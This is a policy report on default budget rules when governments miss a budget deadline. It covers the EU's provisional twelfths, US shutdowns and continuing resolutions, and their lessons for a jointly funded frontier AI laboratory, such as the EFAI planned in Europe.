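# Provisional budgets and automatic continuation when governments do not agree a budget, and what they offer a joint AI lab

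## What happens when a shared budget is not agreed

A provisional budget is temporary permission for a public body to spend when the people who control its money have not agreed a regular budget by the start of the financial year. National parliaments sometimes miss that date, and so do governments that own an organisation together, such as the member states of the European Union or the United Nations. The organisation's default rule sets what it may spend when its members have not agreed a new budget. Some default rules stop most work, while others provide for automatic continuation, which means that spending goes on without any new decision.

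Several researchers and think tanks want governments to jointly build and run a laboratory for frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), and in December 2026 seven European states announced plans for one. Such a laboratory would hold expensive machines and software worth stealing, so a budget dispute could do more harm than a delay to the year's research.

### Permission to spend and money to spend

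When the members of a public body approve its budget, they authorise the staff to spend up to a stated amount for a stated purpose. This permission is called spending authority, or an appropriation in national and EU budgets. It is separate from the cash itself, which a state gets mostly from taxes and borrowing and an international organisation gets mostly from its members. Many international organisations use a formula to set the share each member must pay, called its assessed contribution. Contributions that are due but still unpaid are called arrears.

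Suppose three states own a laboratory, and state A must pay 50% of the laboratory's budget, state B 30% and state C 20%. In year one the laboratory signs a three-year electricity contract at €10 million a year. This creates a commitment, meaning a legally binding promise to pay, of €30 million. The payments, meaning the money that leaves the account, are €10 million in each of the three years. A owes €5 million of that each year, B €3 million and C €2 million.

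In year two the three states fail to agree a budget, but the contract still binds the laboratory and the supplier still bills it. If the default rule stops all spending, the laboratory may have €10 million in the bank and no permission to spend it, and the supplier can charge interest or cut off the power. If instead the states agree the budget on time but A pays nothing, the laboratory has authority to pay €10 million but only €5 million in cash, and A owes the other €5 million. A default rule that lets spending continue supplies the missing permission but not the missing cash, so anyone who wants to keep the power on has to provide for both.

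It also matters whether a default rule covers only payments or new commitments as well. If the rule covers only payments, the laboratory can pay its electricity bills in years two and three, but if the deadlock lasts into year four, the electricity contract will have run out and nobody may sign a new one. If the rule also covers new commitments, staff can sign a new contract, but they could also tie the members for years to contracts that no agreed budget covers. One compromise is to allow only renewals, for the same volume and for no more than a year.

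### Four default rules

Most default rules follow one of four patterns, or a blend of them:

- Spending stops, which protects the members' control over every euro and favours whichever member minds a closure least.
- Spending continues at last year's level, which protects work already under way and favours the members who are content with things as they are.
- Spending continues at last year's level or the level in the new draft budget, whichever is smaller (a lower-of-two limit), which protects the payers from an increase they have not accepted and favours those who want a smaller budget.
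- Spending continues only if the members pass a temporary measure, which protects their right to decide on each extension and favours whoever holds the last votes needed, since that member can ask for something in return.

The European Union's provisional twelfths apply the lower-of-two limit each month. In the United States, when no budget is agreed, the agencies concerned stay funded only if Congress passes a temporary law, called a continuing resolution. Otherwise they go into a funding lapse, or shutdown.

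For example, a laboratory that spent €120 million last year might have two draft budgets for the new year, one that increases spending and one that cuts it.

| Default rule | Yearly limit if the draft is €150 million | Yearly limit if the draft is €90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops | €0 | €0 |
| Last year's level | €120 million | €120 million |
| Lower-of-two limit | €120 million | €90 million |
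| Temporary measure | What the members vote, or €0 | What the members vote, or €0 |

Under the lower-of-two limit, a proposed cut to €90 million takes effect on the first day of the deadlock, although nobody has voted for it. This gives real power to whoever writes the draft, so the founding text has to specify whose draft counts and at what date. Using last year's level alone seems more neutral but causes other problems. If prices rise by 4%, €120 million buys only what about €115 million bought before. If last year's total included €50 million for a building that is now finished, the laboratory is allowed to spend that money on construction it no longer needs, but perhaps not on the machines meant for the building. In an organisation's first year there is no previous budget, so the limit is zero.

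### Proposals for a joint AI lab

In this report, a joint AI lab is an organisation in which several states together fund and govern the development of frontier AI. The idea is most often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the comparison to projects such as CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER, whose fixed costs exceed the budgets of single universities and even of some countries. ITER has seven funding parties: the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an early version of a joint AI lab in 2017. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he wanted a pan-European body with equal financial backing from a majority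 of EU member states, and four years later its status was unclear.

Later proposals describe the lab in more detail. The most restrictive is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), which proposes a treaty making one highly secure facility the only place in the world where anybody may develop advanced AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. *Building CERN for AI* by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) is a European plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It sets out the bodies, membership and funding of a lab for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill (2025) proposes a commercial model based on Intelsat, an organisation that governments created in 1964 to own a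 worldwide satellite communications system. Intelsat's members held shares in it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns that model into a plain-English draft treaty, with a warning that many of the specifics are probably wrong.

The plans differ a good deal on who pays. Hausenloy and colleagues say that member states would support MAGIC collectively, but do not specify each state's share. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about €25 billion of it for datacentres. They want the EU, national governments and companies to make firm commitments up front for most of the early money. Later, the lab could also earn income by licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity. For funding after the first three years, they point to CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of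 finance. In the Forethought draft, members buy equity, and may contribute services or products instead of cash. The United States takes 52%, the eight other founding members take 15% between them, and countries that agree to stay out of frontier training take 10%. The lab sells the remaining 23% in stages to finance successive training runs.

Voting rules decide how easily a budget can be blocked. Petropoulos and colleagues would give each state one representative on a board, with votes that depend partly on investment, a weighted supermajority for major decisions, and possibly a seat for the European Commission to break ties. They do not say whether the annual budget is a major decision, but if it is, a minority can block it. They also want to limit members' influence over the funding of particular programmes, because countries might favour projects that help their own industries. This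 is a good reason for a default rule to fix one total and let the lab's director divide it.

Under the Forethought draft, votes follow equity and most decisions, including the budget, need a simple majority. Only listed major decisions need two thirds, such as choosing the company to build the AI, releasing a model or changing the treaty. The United States would therefore have enough votes to pass a budget alone, and no budget could pass without it. This makes the usual deadlock between members very unlikely, but the lab could still run into trouble over money. The other members may not pay their shares of a budget passed against their wishes. A dispute within the US government would also stall the whole lab, since the American share would need money from Congress.

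None of these plans has a rule for a missed budget. The gap matters most for MAGIC, because its members would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else, so a funding stop there would halt all of it at once. Some of its supporters might not mind. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to stop building whenever it cannot prove its systems safe, so their design already allows for a pause in training. But it is hard to see how their plan could survive a pause in guarding the models already built.

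The European blueprint comes closer to a rule for when members do not agree a budget, but it does not contain one. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the lab suspend the votes of a member that deliberately obstructs its mission, or expel the member in a serious case. This could be read to cover a member that blocks the budget, but the other members would have to agree on the punishment during the dispute, and it is normal for a government to refuse to pay more. Their proposal for a governance plan with triggers set in advance looks more useful. Under that plan, new checks would apply without a fresh negotiation when AI reaches a certain level of capability. The same plan could include a default budget rule, triggered by a date.

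### The European lab announced in December 2026

No joint AI lab was operating at the start of December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned non-profit research laboratory that the French presidency announced on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a European lab would need over three years.

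Most of this funding is private. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits have pledged more than €800 million over five years, partly as computing capacity and engineering help. The states are studying whether to lend up to 100 million hours of computing a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI), equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night all year. Two legal bodies are still in preparation: a consortium of states to share the computing capacity and an entity to run the laboratory.

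The founders can therefore still write a default rule into the founding texts, but the usual wording would fit EFAI badly. The companies' contributions are pledges, not sums set by an assessment formula, and a rule about what the laboratory may spend cannot oblige AMD to contribute anything. The states would mainly contribute machine time, so the rule would have to count chip-hours as well as money. A limit in euros would not settle whether a government that lends its supercomputer must keep lending it during a dispute. A limit at last year's level would also give the laboratory nothing in 2027, its first year, so the founding texts need a separate figure for that year.

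### What the money would buy

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, would be the largest cost. It includes chips, leased machines and electricity. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Petropoulos and colleagues give them an average life of four years, so each idle month uses up about 2% of that life, and a six-month stop wastes about €125 million for every €1 billion of chips. Leases and power contracts are commitments like those in the electricity example, and the bills continue during a stop.

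Last year's budget is also a worse guide to compute than to any other cost. The Forethought note projects from present trends that the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Even if that is several times too high, a lab trying to keep up would need far more money each year. If its spending were held at the old level, it could keep running what it has but would fall behind. Some members might want that while the budget is in dispute.

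The lab spends large sums on construction in the years when it builds a datacentre and little afterwards. A builder can usually wait a few months in return for a fee, and the members can see fairly well what the delay costs them.

Research staff cost less than chips, but a lab that loses them may not get them back. Hiring can be slow even without a budget dispute. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers, had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. AI researchers can already earn more at private companies, and a month without salary would give them a strong reason to leave.

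Security staff guard the buildings, the networks and the model weights, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system and which a thief could copy. Hausenloy and colleagues think a lab of this kind needs measures such as patrols, video surveillance, background checks on scientists and networks with no connection to the internet. Nearly all of these are running costs, and the lab needs them just as much when research stops, because the weights are still there.

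Safety work is the testing, monitoring and research that aims to keep the lab's AI systems from causing harm. A good part of it runs on the same chips as the lab's other research, though in a budget it may look like just another group of salaries. If a default rule paid the safety researchers but switched off their compute, they could do little more than read old results.

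## How the European Union's provisional twelfths work

The European Union's financial year is the calendar year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each annual budget. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, must then agree on it. If they have not adopted a budget by 1 January, the EU switches to provisional twelfths and keeps spending month by month. This is probably the default rule that EFAI's founders know best, and whoever drafts its founding texts may well start by copying it.

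Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the monthly spending limit. Article 16 of the EU's Financial Regulation, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024), adds most of the detail.

### The monthly limit on payments

The regime starts automatically, without a vote, if 31 December passes without an agreement, as Mazur explains in *Annual EU budgetary procedure*, a briefing for members of Parliament. Each month, the EU may then pay out for each chapter of the budget up to one twelfth of that chapter's amount in the previous year's budget or in the draft budget, whichever is lower. A chapter can be quite small. In 1980, milk, wine and tobacco each had one.

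If a chapter had €1,200 million last year and would get €1,080 million under the draft, one twelfth is €100 million of last year's amount and €90 million of the draft. Monthly payments are limited to the lower figure, €90 million. If the draft raised the chapter to €1,500 million, the limit would be €100 million.

"Last year's budget" here means the budget as it stood at the end of the year, after any amendments and transfers between chapters. This keeps the figure up to date, but a chapter that officials emptied in the autumn starts the new year with a limit of zero.

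The limit depends on the Commission's draft, according to the Council's page *The EU's annual budget*. In January 1988 the Council's own draft took priority, and the Commission's preliminary draft was used only because the Council had not produced one, according to a British minister's answer in *EC Budgetary Regime* (1988) in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Using the Commission's draft is safer, because governments that want to cut a programme cannot lower its limit just by writing a smaller number. The equivalent in a joint AI lab would be the director's draft. The director could lower a chapter's limit by proposing less for it, but could never raise it above last year's level.

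### The limit on commitments

Article 16 sets a higher limit on commitments than on payments. On 1 January the EU may commit a quarter of the chapter's total for last year, and it may commit another twelfth for each month that has passed. The total may not exceed the amount in the draft budget. In the example, the EU can commit €300 million under the chapter at the start of the year and €600 million after three months.

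| Month | Total commitments allowed so far | Total payments allowed by the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | €300 million | €90 million |
| April | €600 million | €360 million |
| September | €1,080 million | €810 million |
| December | €1,080 million | €1,080 million |

The proposed cut therefore reduces payments from the first month but does not limit commitments until September, when the formula would allow €1,100 million and the draft caps them at €1,080 million. This helps an organisation that signs most of its contracts early in the year, but it is risky because by April the chapter's commitments can reach €600 million while its payments reach only €360 million.

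Read literally, the formula can let commitments exceed last year's total when the draft budget is higher, a feature that a drafter should not copy. If last year's budget was €1,200 million and the draft is €1,500 million, the limit reaches €1,200 million on 1 October and €1,400 million in December. Few deadlocks last that long, but a lab's rule could prevent this by capping commitments at last year's total.

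The Financial Regulation also lets officials prepare before the year ends. From 15 October they may commit money for the following year's routine administrative costs, as long as the last budget approved that kind of spending. They may commit up to a quarter of the current year's amount, or up to three quarters for the routine running of the main farm fund. A lab could use a similar clause to renew its electricity and guarding contracts in the autumn, before anyone knows whether the budget talks will succeed.

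### Extra twelfths

Some bills do not come in equal monthly parts. To cover these, the Commission can propose extra twelfths and the Council can authorise them by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single state can block them. The Council has to show that the EU needs the money to continue its work. It can normally add up to four twelfths, for commitments as well as payments, and must grant them whole.

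Suppose the chapter in the example has to pay €300 million for a lease in February. Its ordinary limit for the month is €90 million, so it is €210 million short. Two extra twelfths would add only €180 million, so the Council has to authorise three, which add €270 million.

Parliament then has 30 days to object. A majority of all its members, including those who are absent, can vote to reduce the amount, and the Commission must then make a new proposal. If Parliament does nothing, the decision takes effect after the 30 days, or sooner if Parliament tells the other institutions that it does not want a reduction. Treating silence as consent is a sensible way to share control, but the process is too slow for a large bill due in the first days of January.

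Extra twelfths normally bring forward money that the chapter would have received later in the year. If four are not enough to prevent a break in the EU's work, the Council and Parliament can use the same procedure to let spending on the chapter exceed its total in last year's budget. Total spending still may not exceed the overall total of last year's budget or of the draft budget.

Once Parliament and the Council adopt the budget, it applies retroactively to the whole year, and whatever the EU has spent under the twelfths counts against the new amounts. If the new budget gives a chapter much less than last year, the programme has to fit the entire cut into the remaining months. The lower-of-two limit reduces this risk by applying the draft's cuts from January.

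### Where the cash comes from

Article 315 leaves the member states' contributions mostly to other rules, but the EU has still kept its revenue coming in. In 1988 customs duties and farm levies reached the EU budget as normal, and the states kept paying their contributions from value-added tax at the amounts in the previous year's budget. The United Kingdom paid £179.05 million on 4 January, according to the same answer in Hansard.

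The Financial Regulation has a stronger version for certain supplementary research programmes that member states finance with separate contributions. Those states must pay seven twelfths of the year's amount by 31 January and the rest by 15 July. If there is no budget, they pay on the basis of the previous year's figure. This gives the programme over half its cash in the first month, when it may need it most, and fixes what each state owes without a vote. For a joint AI lab, it may be a better model than Article 315.

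### What the rule cannot pay for

The Commission published a list of the regime's likely effects in November 2010, after talks on the 2011 budget collapsed. EUbusiness' *EU Budget 2011* (2010) reproduces the list. One effect was that any new body without a line in the 2010 budget would get no money. The EU was then setting up its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service. The service had its own section in the 2010 budget, but the section was empty, so one twelfth of it would have been zero.

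Three new supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets were in a slightly better position, because they were to get 40% of their money from the EU budget and 60% from national contributions. Without an EU budget they would also have lacked an establishment plan, the list of posts that lets a body recruit. The Commission thought they could carry on for a while as the committees they already were, with temporary staff paid from the national contributions. A joint lab that opens during a deadlock could likewise start in a reduced form if it had a second source of money.

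Provisional twelfths were also poorly suited to large payments due at one time of year. Member states pay farmers their direct aid and then claim it back from the EU, mostly in January and February. The Commission expected this to cost close to €40 billion in 2011, but a monthly twelfth of that is only about €3.3 billion. A lab that paid for computing capacity a year in advance would have the same problem. Twelfths left no room for growing costs either. The fusion reactor ITER needed an extra €1.4 billion from the EU over several years, and after the talks failed nobody could guarantee it.

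The regime also worked badly in emergencies. The EU could only draw on its Solidarity Fund, which helps after disasters, by amending the budget, and there would be no budget to amend. Its Emergency Aid Reserve had run out by the end of 2010, so its twelfths for the new year would be zero. A lab should consider this before putting its reserve for security incidents in an ordinary chapter. If the lab spends the whole reserve in November, a rule that copies Article 16 will give it nothing in January.

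In December 2020 officials gave a similar warning when Hungary and Poland were blocking the EU's long-term budget over a new mechanism that tied EU money to the rule of law. Agence Europe's *‘Rule of law mechanism’ could apply* (2020) reports that under provisional twelfths the EU could not have financed new programmes, including Horizon Europe, its research programme for the next seven years. Officials also expected to cut payments in 2021 by €25–30 billion if there was no new decision on the EU's revenue. They estimated that cohesion policy, which supports poorer regions, would be cut by 50–75%.

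None of this happened in either year, because the institutions reached agreement in time. The warnings were forecasts by officials who wanted a deal and may have emphasised the worst case. The empty sections and missing budget lines, however, follow from simple arithmetic.

### The four years that began on provisional twelfths

Provisional twelfths applied in 1980, 1985, 1987 and 1988, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989). The EU was then the European Communities, and farm support was by far its largest programme.

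In the first case, Parliament rejected the whole draft budget on 13 December 1979, and the Communities still had no budget on 25 June 1980. By then farm spending was running ahead of its twelfths, because the Communities had to support farm prices whatever the budget allowed. The Commission asked for extra twelfths worth about 937 million European units of account, the Communities' accounting currency, and the Council authorised 767 million on 9 June. Almost half of the authorised amount was one extra twelfth for milk. For fruit and vegetables, the Commission wanted five more twelfths and the Council authorised four. Dankert (1980), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Budgets*, complained for Parliament's budget committee that the Council had not explained these changes.

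The committee objected even more strongly to moving money between chapters. The chapters for fruit and vegetables and for wine were about to use up their allowance for the year, so the Commission wanted to move 84.3 million to them from cereals and sugar. The committee refused because the rules did not mention transfers during provisional twelfths. It thought the regime was meant to be neutral and that no chapter's share should change before there was a new budget. The Council's decision seemed to allow such transfers anyway, in wording that Dankert called ambiguous.

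Both sides had a point. Managers who can move money freely can rewrite the budget during a deadlock, but without that freedom one activity may stop while another has money to spare. In a lab, I expect such shortages to come up more often than managers rewriting the budget, because computing costs are hard to predict.

A drafter can specify in advance which budget chapters money may move between during a deadlock, and the largest share that may move.

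The dispute also showed how the looser limit on commitments can weaken the limit on payments. The Commission paid member states advances for farm support, and the Council treated these as commitments, so up to three months' worth could go out in the first month. Dankert pointed out that an advance automatically became a payment two or three months later. By the time Parliament could vote on extra twelfths, the money had in effect gone. The practice still continued. In each of the four years, the Commission received a quarter of the year's farm commitments in January and used them to meet farm payments, which were heaviest early in the year.

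In the second case, Parliament rejected the 1985 draft by 390 votes to 5, a minister reported in Hansard (1985). According to another answer in Hansard (1985), it did so because the draft did not cover twelve months of revenue and spending, although the Council had promised to find the rest by October. Parliament evidently preferred month-by-month funding to a budget that would run out before the year ended.

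In July 1986, in a dispute over that year's budget, the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Parliament's president could not declare a budget adopted if it exceeded a legal cap on budget growth without the Council's agreement to raise the cap. In December the European Parliament voted for a 1987 budget that exceeded the cap, which stood at 8.1%, and the Council had not agreed to raise it. The minister who had represented the Council told the British Parliament that 1987 would therefore begin on provisional twelfths (Hansard, 1986). The 1988 budget year also began on provisional twelfths.

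### Why the EU has avoided the regime since 1988

By the late 1980s these disputes often delayed budgets by several months, according to *Reform of the Community budget*, a history from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre. In February 1988 the heads of government adopted a reform package named after Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, and in June the institutions signed an agreement on budgetary discipline. Since then the institutions have set spending ceilings for several years at a time, and each annual budget has to stay within them. This arrangement is now called the multiannual financial framework (MFF).

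Four of the nine years from 1980 to 1988 began without a budget, and none has since. The ceilings are probably the main reason, because they leave much less to dispute each autumn. The present conciliation procedure, which gives 27 members of Parliament and 27 representatives of the Council 21 days to find a compromise, dates only from the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, so it cannot explain the first two decades of budgets agreed on time. It helps now, as does an early start. The Commission usually presents its draft in the spring, although the treaty allows it to wait until 1 September.

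The 2027 budget shows how narrow the yearly argument has become. On 11 November 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed on €199.7 billion in commitments and €211.5 billion in payments. According to *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), by Parliament's research service (EPRS), Parliament won just over €300 million more for its priorities than the Commission had proposed, or about 0.15% of commitments. The deal left €710.1 million unused below the ceilings.

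Interest on the EU's pandemic recovery debt was €4.92 billion above the plan for 2027, a much larger sum that could have caused trouble. The institutions had already agreed to split such overruns evenly between the annual budget and money released from cancelled commitments. A joint lab could treat electricity prices in the same way.

The Council adopted the EU's 2027 budget on 23 November, and Parliament approved it two days later by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026). The EU will therefore not use provisional twelfths in January 2027.

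### When the seven-year ceilings run out

The ceilings have their own default rule. Under Article 312(4) of the same treaty, if the EU has not adopted a new framework in time, the ceilings and other provisions for the last year of the old one stay in force until it does. Parliament and the Council can then go on agreeing annual budgets under the old ceilings, but the extension does not itself authorise spending. If they fail to agree an annual budget, provisional twelfths apply.

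The third layer is the separate law behind each EU programme. It has caused the most worry because many of these laws have an end date. In May 2020, with the 2021–2027 framework still unsettled, the European Parliament's *A safety net to protect the beneficiaries of EU programmes* (2020) warned that these dates could undermine the safety net. Article 312(4) would have given the EU a ceiling of about €172 billion for 2021, but the programmes due to spend the money would have expired. Parliament asked the Commission to propose extending the laws. The governments agreed the new framework that December, according to EPRS (2026), so the safety net was not needed.

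A joint lab could face the same gap. EFAI's pledges and planned loans of computing time all cover five years, and a rule that continues last year's budget will not help much if all the agreements behind that budget end on the same day. The simplest remedy is to let each agreement continue for a fixed period, perhaps a year, whenever its successor is late.

The current framework ends on 31 December 2027, and EU leaders failed to agree on its successor at a summit that broke up early on 27 November 2026. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had proposed €1.78 trillion for 2028–2034, down from nearly €2 trillion in the Commission's plan, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more for defence, while Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions. The leaders will try again on 17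 and 18 December.

The negotiators are in a hurry more than a year ahead because the programme laws have to follow in 2027 and any one government can veto the framework. France votes for a president in the spring, and AP's *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron has said he could not conclude a deal after 31 December. Member states must also ratify the revenue decision behind the framework. If the talks drag on through 2027, the EU may have to start 2028 on a kind of emergency budget, and inSüdthüringen's *EU-Haushalt* (2026) warns that planned programmes for research, health, education and young people could then not start.

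A delay under Article 312(4) would favour the governments that want to pay less, because seven years at the 2027 level of commitments would total about €1.4 trillion before inflation, well below Costa's proposal. Governments that want new defence money would have to wait for it. Farming and regional aid would still have spending ceilings, but could continue only if Parliament and the Council extended the laws behind them in time.

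## How the United States stops and restarts spending

When the United States misses its budget deadline, much of the government closes, whereas the European Union goes on spending at a limited rate. The federal financial year begins on 1 October, and Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills by then, each for a group of departments. A department whose bill has not become law loses its spending authority at midnight, unless Congress has passed a continuing resolution to cover it. Funding lapsed in this way three times between October 2025 and April 2026.

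### Why a missing budget closes offices

Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury unless a law has appropriated it. This rule stops payments, but officials could still sign contracts and hope that Congress would provide the money later. Nineteenth-century departments often spent their budgets early, kept signing contracts, and then asked Congress to cover debts it could hardly refuse to pay.

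Congress responded with the Antideficiency Act, which it built up in stages from 1870. The act forbids officials to make commitments before they have an appropriation to cover them, or to accept voluntary work except in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. An official who knowingly breaks the rule on commitments can go to prison for up to two years.

For about a century, agencies did not think the Antideficiency Act obliged them to close when their funding lapsed. During the funding gaps of the 1970s they put off hiring and travel but kept working, because they expected Congress to fund them retroactively, as it usually did. In April 1980 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised President Jimmy Carter that the act did not allow this. An agency without an appropriation had to stop work, except for tasks needed to close in an orderly way, and the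 Justice Department would prosecute officials who kept working. The Federal Trade Commission closed for a day soon afterwards. In a second opinion in January 1981, Civiletti explained which emergency work could continue, and Congress narrowed the exception for emergency work in 1990.

Supporters of reform emphasize this history. One argues in *What They Are Saying*, a collection from the office of Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, that Congress "never meant for shutdowns to be possible". That is a fair account of what Congress intended up to 1980, but Congress has not overturned the 1980 opinion in the more than 45 years since.

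If a joint AI lab's founding text does not cover a missed budget, the lab's lawyers will have to decide what a deadlock means, possibly in its first week.

### Who keeps working, and why nobody pays them

In a lapse, each agency sorts its staff into two groups. People whose work falls under the emergency exception, including air traffic controllers, airport screeners and prison guards, must come in. The agency furloughs most of the others, sending them home and forbidding them to work. A furloughed scientist may not keep an experiment going for free, because the act also bans voluntary work.

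Since 1990 the exception has covered only work whose suspension would imminently threaten life or property. It clearly covers guarding a store of plutonium, but it does not cover research that might prevent an accident in two years' time.

The people who stay at work are not paid during the shutdown. The exception allows the government to owe them wages as they work, but the Treasury has no appropriation from which to pay them. Under a 2019 law, both they and the employees sent home receive back pay when funding returns. Employees of government contractors have no such guarantee, so a joint lab that hired its guards or datacentre technicians through contractors would need to consider them separately.

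Some unpaid staff stop coming to work because the promised back pay will arrive too late to cover this month's rent. During the 35-day lapse of 2018–19, flights were grounded and delayed along the east coast because 10 air traffic controllers at two airports were absent, according to NerdWallet. A rule that keeps essential staff at work without paying them may therefore fail after a few weeks.

Much of the government can keep spending when Congress does not pass its annual spending bills. These bills pay for only about a quarter of federal programmes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns*. Standing laws fund pensions and most health insurance. The postal service runs on its own revenue, and the patent office stayed open in October 2025 on fees it had collected earlier. Other bodies have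 money left from earlier years, or appropriations that last several years.

A reserve can also keep a programme going, but only if someone is willing to spend it. When the 2025 funding lapse reached its second month, the administration declined to spend a contingency reserve on food assistance until federal judges ordered it to, and millions of households waited for their November benefits. If a joint lab has a reserve for deadlocks, its founding text should set the date when the director must start spending it.

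### Three lapses in seven months

| Dates | Length | Who lost funding | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | 43 days | Agencies under all 12 bills | Three full-year budgets, and temporary funding for the rest |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | 4 days | Agencies under six bills | Full-year budgets for all but Homeland Security |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 76 days | Department of Homeland Security | A full-year budget for most of the department |

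The first of these was the longest full shutdown in US history. Senate Democrats wanted to extend expiring health insurance subsidies and reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but got neither. The law that reopened the government funded agencies under nine of the 12 bills only until 30 January, 11 weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

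Congress missed that deadline as well. It had passed three more budgets by then, including those for the Energy and Commerce departments, so the lapse that began on 31 January covered the six remaining bills. The law of 3 February enacted five of them and funded Homeland Security for less than two more weeks.

The Homeland Security dispute was about the tactics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), after federal agents shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January. Democrats refused to fund the department without new restrictions on ICE and the Border Patrol. On 25 March a bill to fund it failed in a procedural vote, with 54 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed a three-fifths majority, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). The deal of 30 April contained none of the restrictions but gave ICE and the Border Patrol no new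 annual money.

ICE and the Border Patrol could keep operating during the lapse because a separate law had given them tens of billions of dollars in July 2025 to spend over several years. The lapse mainly affected the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, whose funding was not in dispute. The same could easily happen at a joint lab. If the disputed programme has multi-year money and the guards depend on the annual budget, a deadlock will hurt the guards first.

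The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces economic estimates for Congress, estimated the effects of the first lapse on 29 October 2025, while it was still under way. It considered three possible lengths, of which six weeks was the closest to the actual 43 days. For a six-week lapse, it expected annualized growth in the last quarter of the year to be 1.5 percentage points lower. The economy would recover most of the lost output later, but about $11 billion would be lost permanently, mainly because furloughed staff had not worked. The CBO had estimated a permanent loss of $3 billion from the 2018–19 lapse, which closed only part of the government.

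Shutdowns also have a large direct cost. At the start of the 2025 lapse, the CBO expected agencies to furlough about 750,000 people a day, at a daily cost of about $400 million in pay and benefits. Over 43 days that would come to about $17 billion, which the government owed in full even though it had barred these people from working. A shutdown therefore does not save the payers much, and a government that hopes to cut a joint lab's costs by blocking its budget should expect the same.

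### What happened to nuclear security, cyber defence and AI testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest US government equivalent to a lab that must guard something dangerous while researching it. On 20 October 2025 it furloughed about 1,400 federal employees, its first furloughs since it was created in 2000, and kept fewer than 400 at work. Until then it had used money left over from earlier budgets, which lasted 19 days. Contractors run the weapons laboratories and plants, and most of them had enough money left to continue for longer.

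The emergency exception kept contract guards at the stockpile, but many of the employees who supervise them were furloughed. Supervision can look postponable on any given day, so a lab's founders would have to decide whether the staff who check the guards count as security staff.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend government networks, power grids and other infrastructure against hackers. The plan for the October 2025 shutdown was to keep 889 of its 2,540 staff working, or about 35%. A 2015 law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about attacks expired on the same day as the budget. This gave companies more reason to withhold warnings at a time when CISA had fewer people to read them.

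CISA is part of Homeland Security, so it went through all three lapses, which together covered 123 of the 212 days between 1 October 2025 and 30 April 2026. The harm is hard to measure because no count includes intrusions that nobody was there to notice.

The government's testing centre for frontier AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It lost its annual funding during the 43-day shutdown but not in 2026, because Commerce already had its full-year budget. The Antideficiency Act lets work continue without funding if stopping it would imminently threaten life or property, but nobody knows whether a new model poses such a threat until somebody has tested it. AI companies cooperate with the centre voluntarily, so they could keep releasing models while its staff were furloughed.

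This is a good reason for a joint lab not to copy the American test. Most safety work is a search for dangers that nobody has established yet, so almost none of it would pass a test of imminent threat. A list of named activities in the founding text would protect safety work better than a general exception for emergencies.

### How a continuing resolution restarts spending

In 2026 Congress passed a continuing resolution unusually early. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, nearly two months before the deadline, because senators were "still smarting" from the recent funding lapses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves funding bill to avoid a shutdown before the election* (2026). The House agreed by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the President signed it the next day. The resolution runs until 11 December 2026.

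The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) contains the standard clauses. Section 101 continues last year's projects at last year's "rate for operations". The White House budget office usually releases the money in proportion to the days covered. The law covers 72 days, so a programme that had $120 million for 2026 could expect about $23.7 million for that period.

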